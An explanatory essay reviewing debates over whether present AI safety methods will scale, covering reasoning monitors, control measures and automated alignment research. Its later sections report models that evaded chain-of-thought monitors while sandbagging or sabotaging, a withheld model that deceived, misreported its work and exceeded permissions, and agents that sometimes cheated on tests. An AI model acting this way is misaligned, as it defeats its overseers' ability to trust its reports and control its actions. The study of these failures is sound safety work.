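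Under the plan, developers would first try to train an aligned model, using other AI systems to help people judge its work. In case that fails, they would also monitor the model and limit its access, much as a company guards against an employee it doesn't fully trust.

Shah and colleagues give six reasons for expecting the current paradigm to continue. They argue that compute, data and better algorithms drove past progress, that all three can plausibly keep growing at their recent rates for another five years, and that further growth should keep improving AI. They also argue that present methods have most of the money, hardware and trained people, that the success of these methods gives investors less reason to fund anything else, and that no alternative looks nearly as promising. They concede that rising costs could push investors toward cheaper methods, and that paradigms have changed many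 times in the history of science.

They also say that if present methods stopped improving, much of their research would become less relevant, but so would the dangers it was meant to prevent. If a new paradigm replaced the present one, many of their plans would no longer be suitable and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. Being wrong about a new paradigm would be much more serious, and their evidence against one is weaker. They can cite measurements of how compute and algorithms have improved AI, but their case against a new paradigm rests mostly on incentives and on not knowing of a good rival.

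The definition is also very broad. Shah and colleagues mention, as real alternatives, copies of human minds and systems that make little use of learning, like the expert systems of the 1980s. LeCun's world models and Silver's trial-and-error learners both learn from large amounts of experience, so they would probably count as the current paradigm. This breadth makes the assumption likely to come true but less useful for choosing a safety method. For example, a developer can check a language model partly by reading the reasoning it writes down, but a JEPA system plans with lists of numbers that nobody can read in the same way.

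### OpenAI's four-year deadline

In July 2023 OpenAI took almost the opposite position on safety methods. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which the company thought could arrive within the decade. OpenAI said that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence" because they rely on people to supervise the AI, and that new scientific breakthroughs were needed.

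OpenAI nevertheless set a deadline of four years. It promised the team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20 percent of the compute the company had already secured. This amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's total compute had doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen to 1.25 percent by 2027.

The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and run it at a very large scale. AI systems would help people judge work that was too hard for them to check alone. The team would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for problems inside the network, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them. Each step could start with techniques that existed in 2023, so OpenAI could schedule the work of building the researcher, though not what it would discover.

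According to *What is superalignment?*, OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever, Leike and other safety researchers left the company. The team had existed for ten months, which is too short to show whether four years would have been enough.

Researchers still pursue the idea, though the team no longer exists. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company is building an automated AI researcher partly to use it for alignment work. Leike has continued this line of research with colleagues at Anthropic.

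### Yudkowsky: success on weak systems may not carry over

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has long argued that safety methods which work on weak systems are likely to fail on very capable ones. Developers can correct a weak model that misbehaves, but they may not get the chance to correct one that can deceive them or escape their control. When they build the first dangerous system, they therefore have to rely on evidence from systems that weren't dangerous.

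Shah and colleagues answer this with another assumption, which they call approximate continuity. They don't expect large, sudden jumps in AI capability while compute and research effort grow gradually. Developers could then test their safety methods on each slightly better model and fix whatever no longer worked.

Even a method with a 95 percent chance of surviving each new generation of models has only about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten generations without repair. That would be tolerable if developers noticed each failure before it did much harm. Gradual progress makes this easier but doesn't guarantee it, because a model could behave well whenever people seemed to be watching. The main disagreement is therefore about whether developers will see the failures in time. Tests on today's models can't fully settle this, since Yudkowsky's worry is about models that are better at hiding failures.

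### Kokotajlo: safe methods may fall behind

Daniel Kokotajlo raised a different problem in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*. He expected the most capable AI to come from training the best algorithms on the best tasks and data. A safety scheme usually calls for some other kind of training, such as having the system debate in front of human judges. If developers train a system this way from the start, it will probably be less capable than its rivals. If they first build the most capable system they can and then retrain it, the system may already have goals of its own and learn to hide them during retraining.

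A safe system could fall behind by costing more or by arriving later. Kokotajlo worried more about the delay, because in the meantime people would know how to build powerful AI but not how to make it safe.

One reply in the comments was to train for ability and safety at the same time, so that a system could learn to answer people's questions about what it knew while it was still learning its main task. Another reply was that predicting text might not give a system goals, in which case it would be safe to build the capable system first. Kokotajlo was sceptical, but he added to his post that his dilemma didn't really arise for systems of that kind. A participant who had doubted the idea later wrote that pretrained language models had mostly turned out fine and probably didn't act as agents with their own goals.

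Developers followed the second route, pretraining a model on text and then training it to be helpful, and for several years this worked better than Kokotajlo had feared. But they now add a lot of reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, and Pachocki warns that a model that begins with well-behaved patterns of thought can then learn to bend them to justify whatever achieves its goal. He thinks this probably contributed to recent security incidents involving another company's model. If he is right, the dilemma has partly returned, because making models more capable this way can undo their earlier safety training.

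### Byrnes: a method that does not learn by imitation

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects AGI to come from a method that nobody has invented yet. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he predicts a change much bigger than the one from recurrent networks to transformers, leading to AI that learns roughly as the human brain does. He agrees with most researchers that today's language models are not secretly plotting against people, but he doesn't think this is much evidence about their successors.

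Byrnes starts from the premise that a language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining. Because pretraining teaches the model to continue human text, it picks up human habits, including ordinary kindness and honesty, along with human skills. Byrnes illustrates the effect of pretraining with partly invented numbers for a difficult proof. An untrained model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing it correctly. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1 percent, human feedback to 1 percent, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30 percent. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95 percent of the improvement, and later training mostly selects among things the model could already do.

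The brain-like AI that Byrnes has in mind would not imitate people automatically. If it saw somebody help a stranger, it would learn how people behave, but it would have no reason to do the same unless that served its goals. Those goals would come from a reward function, the part of the program that scores its results. Developers would have to write one that made the system care about people, and nobody knows how. Byrnes also thinks that using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, which is central to Google DeepMind's plan, is unlikely to help with this kind of AI.

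No one can test this directly, because the system doesn't exist. In 2016, Christiano responded to similar worries by arguing that even a new kind of AGI would probably share many techniques with known kinds, so work on those would still be useful. Byrnes accepts that brain-like AI would be a form of machine learning, but thinks the differences within machine learning are large enough to matter. He researches how to write the missing reward function, and is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about solving the problem.

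Part of the argument applies even if no new method appears. If training on human text makes language models fairly safe, they should become less safe as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Byrnes cites users who found that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. These reports are weak evidence, but the tests developers ran in 2026 give a better idea of whether safety methods are keeping up.

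### Reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI's main way of checking how its models behave in new situations is to monitor their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki says OpenAI rewards the result of this reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself. The model then has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its chain of thought. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that, according to Gizmodo, called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

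OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information. The accompanying technical document, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, called the change "a substantial decrease". In some tests, OpenAI's monitors failed to detect when the model deliberately underperformed or carried out sabotage.

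In most of these tests, OpenAI had told Astra to avoid detection, so they show what it can do when asked, but not that it hides things in ordinary use. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flagging system relied on reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could have come from Astra revealing less.

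Pachocki attributes the trend to several changes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at managing their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them solve more problems without writing anything down. These changes all come from refining and extending present methods for building language models, and they have weakened one of the main ways of checking those models.

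A change in Astra's design caused further concern. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more of their thinking without writing it out. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Such a standard might help, but a company that followed it could be giving up a more capable design, the kind of disadvantage Kokotajlo's 2019 post described.

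Pachocki hopes OpenAI can make the reasoning easier to monitor again, or train monitors that directly examine the network's internal activity. He still expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on whether developers can trust their monitoring.

### The model that OpenAI held back

Less than a month after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to exceed its permissions without checking first.

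Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the new model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. These improvements may be related to the problem. A model that works around every obstacle gets more done, but some obstacles are limits the user set on purpose. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said finding the right balance remained difficult.

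The tests caught the problem before the public could use the model. But OpenAI's training had not prevented it, even though the company had just described Astra as a significant step forward in alignment. An improvement in one version evidently doesn't necessarily carry over to the next. The size of the decline is hard to judge because OpenAI ran the tests itself and the press accounts give no scores. OpenAI also didn't yet know the cause, so we can't tell whether extra reinforcement learning was responsible, as Byrnes's argument would suggest.

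On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their access to the internet. Cutting off access is a sensible precaution and fits Google DeepMind's second line of defence. It limits the damage a badly behaved model can do during training, but it doesn't make the model behave better.

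### Automating the repairs

An encouraging result from 2026 comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner done through an Anthropic research programme. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to reduce, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the scores.

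Each problem had three to five public tests that the agents could try to improve on without seeing the questions. Chen and colleagues kept another test hidden to check whether any improvement was real. They also had an automated auditor put the trained models into new situations. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before it ran.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. They improved scores on the hidden test for all ten problems and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of the 1,601 methods the agents tried, but none of the reported successes involved cheating.

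Anthropic reports in its summary that the methods did not degrade the models' capabilities, but scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for degradation allowed these drops because it could reliably detect only those of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their appendix, where they describe the check as ruling out a collapse.

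They also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method did better on all seven problems the researchers worked on. For deception, the agents closed about 85 percent of the gap and the average human proposal 20 percent, though the best human proposal came much closer. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Costs may be a more useful comparison. A full run by five agents cost up to $960, at about $4 an hour for each agent and not counting the processors, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

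In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This was a small test of the Superalignment team's plan to use an AI system to align a stronger one. The difference in ability was tiny, though, at 156 against 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Sonnet 5 had also been trying to improve its score on the same kind of audit that produced the final result, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the hidden tests.

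### Repairs and discoveries

The agents mostly refined published methods. For flattery, 98 percent of their proposals used one known technique, which trains a model on its own non-flattering answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered novel, the resulting methods did at least as well on the main tests. In separate audits, the novel method did much better on one problem and worse on another. Giving the agents a human researcher's idea to start from made no clear difference.

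This is very useful if alignment is mainly a matter of fixing many separate faults that developers can measure. If alignment needs the breakthroughs that OpenAI called for in 2023, the study is much less reassuring. Agents can improve a score only when somebody has written a test, and the most dangerous failures may be rare or may first appear in a more capable model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, had earlier given agents a more open problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. They reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. That problem is closer to what Superalignment set out to solve, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did badly when they had to judge which ideas were worth pursuing.

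Somebody also has to check the agents' work when no test can do it. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a forum essay, proposes using the agents first on experiments that people can verify, including experiments on better ways to evaluate AI. People could then use those better methods to check research that is harder to judge. The agents might also be misaligned, which the essay treats as a separate obstacle because they might do good work on the easy tasks and sabotage the important ones.

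Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that Pachocki says can weaken good behaviour. They warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback takes longer to get. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each trial took two days instead of half an hour, five agents with one processor each could test only five methods in the time they took to test about 150.

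Developers could run more trials at once, which would take compute away from other work, or wait for the results before training a more capable model. Pachocki thinks they will have to slow down. He wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had agreed on shared safety standards.
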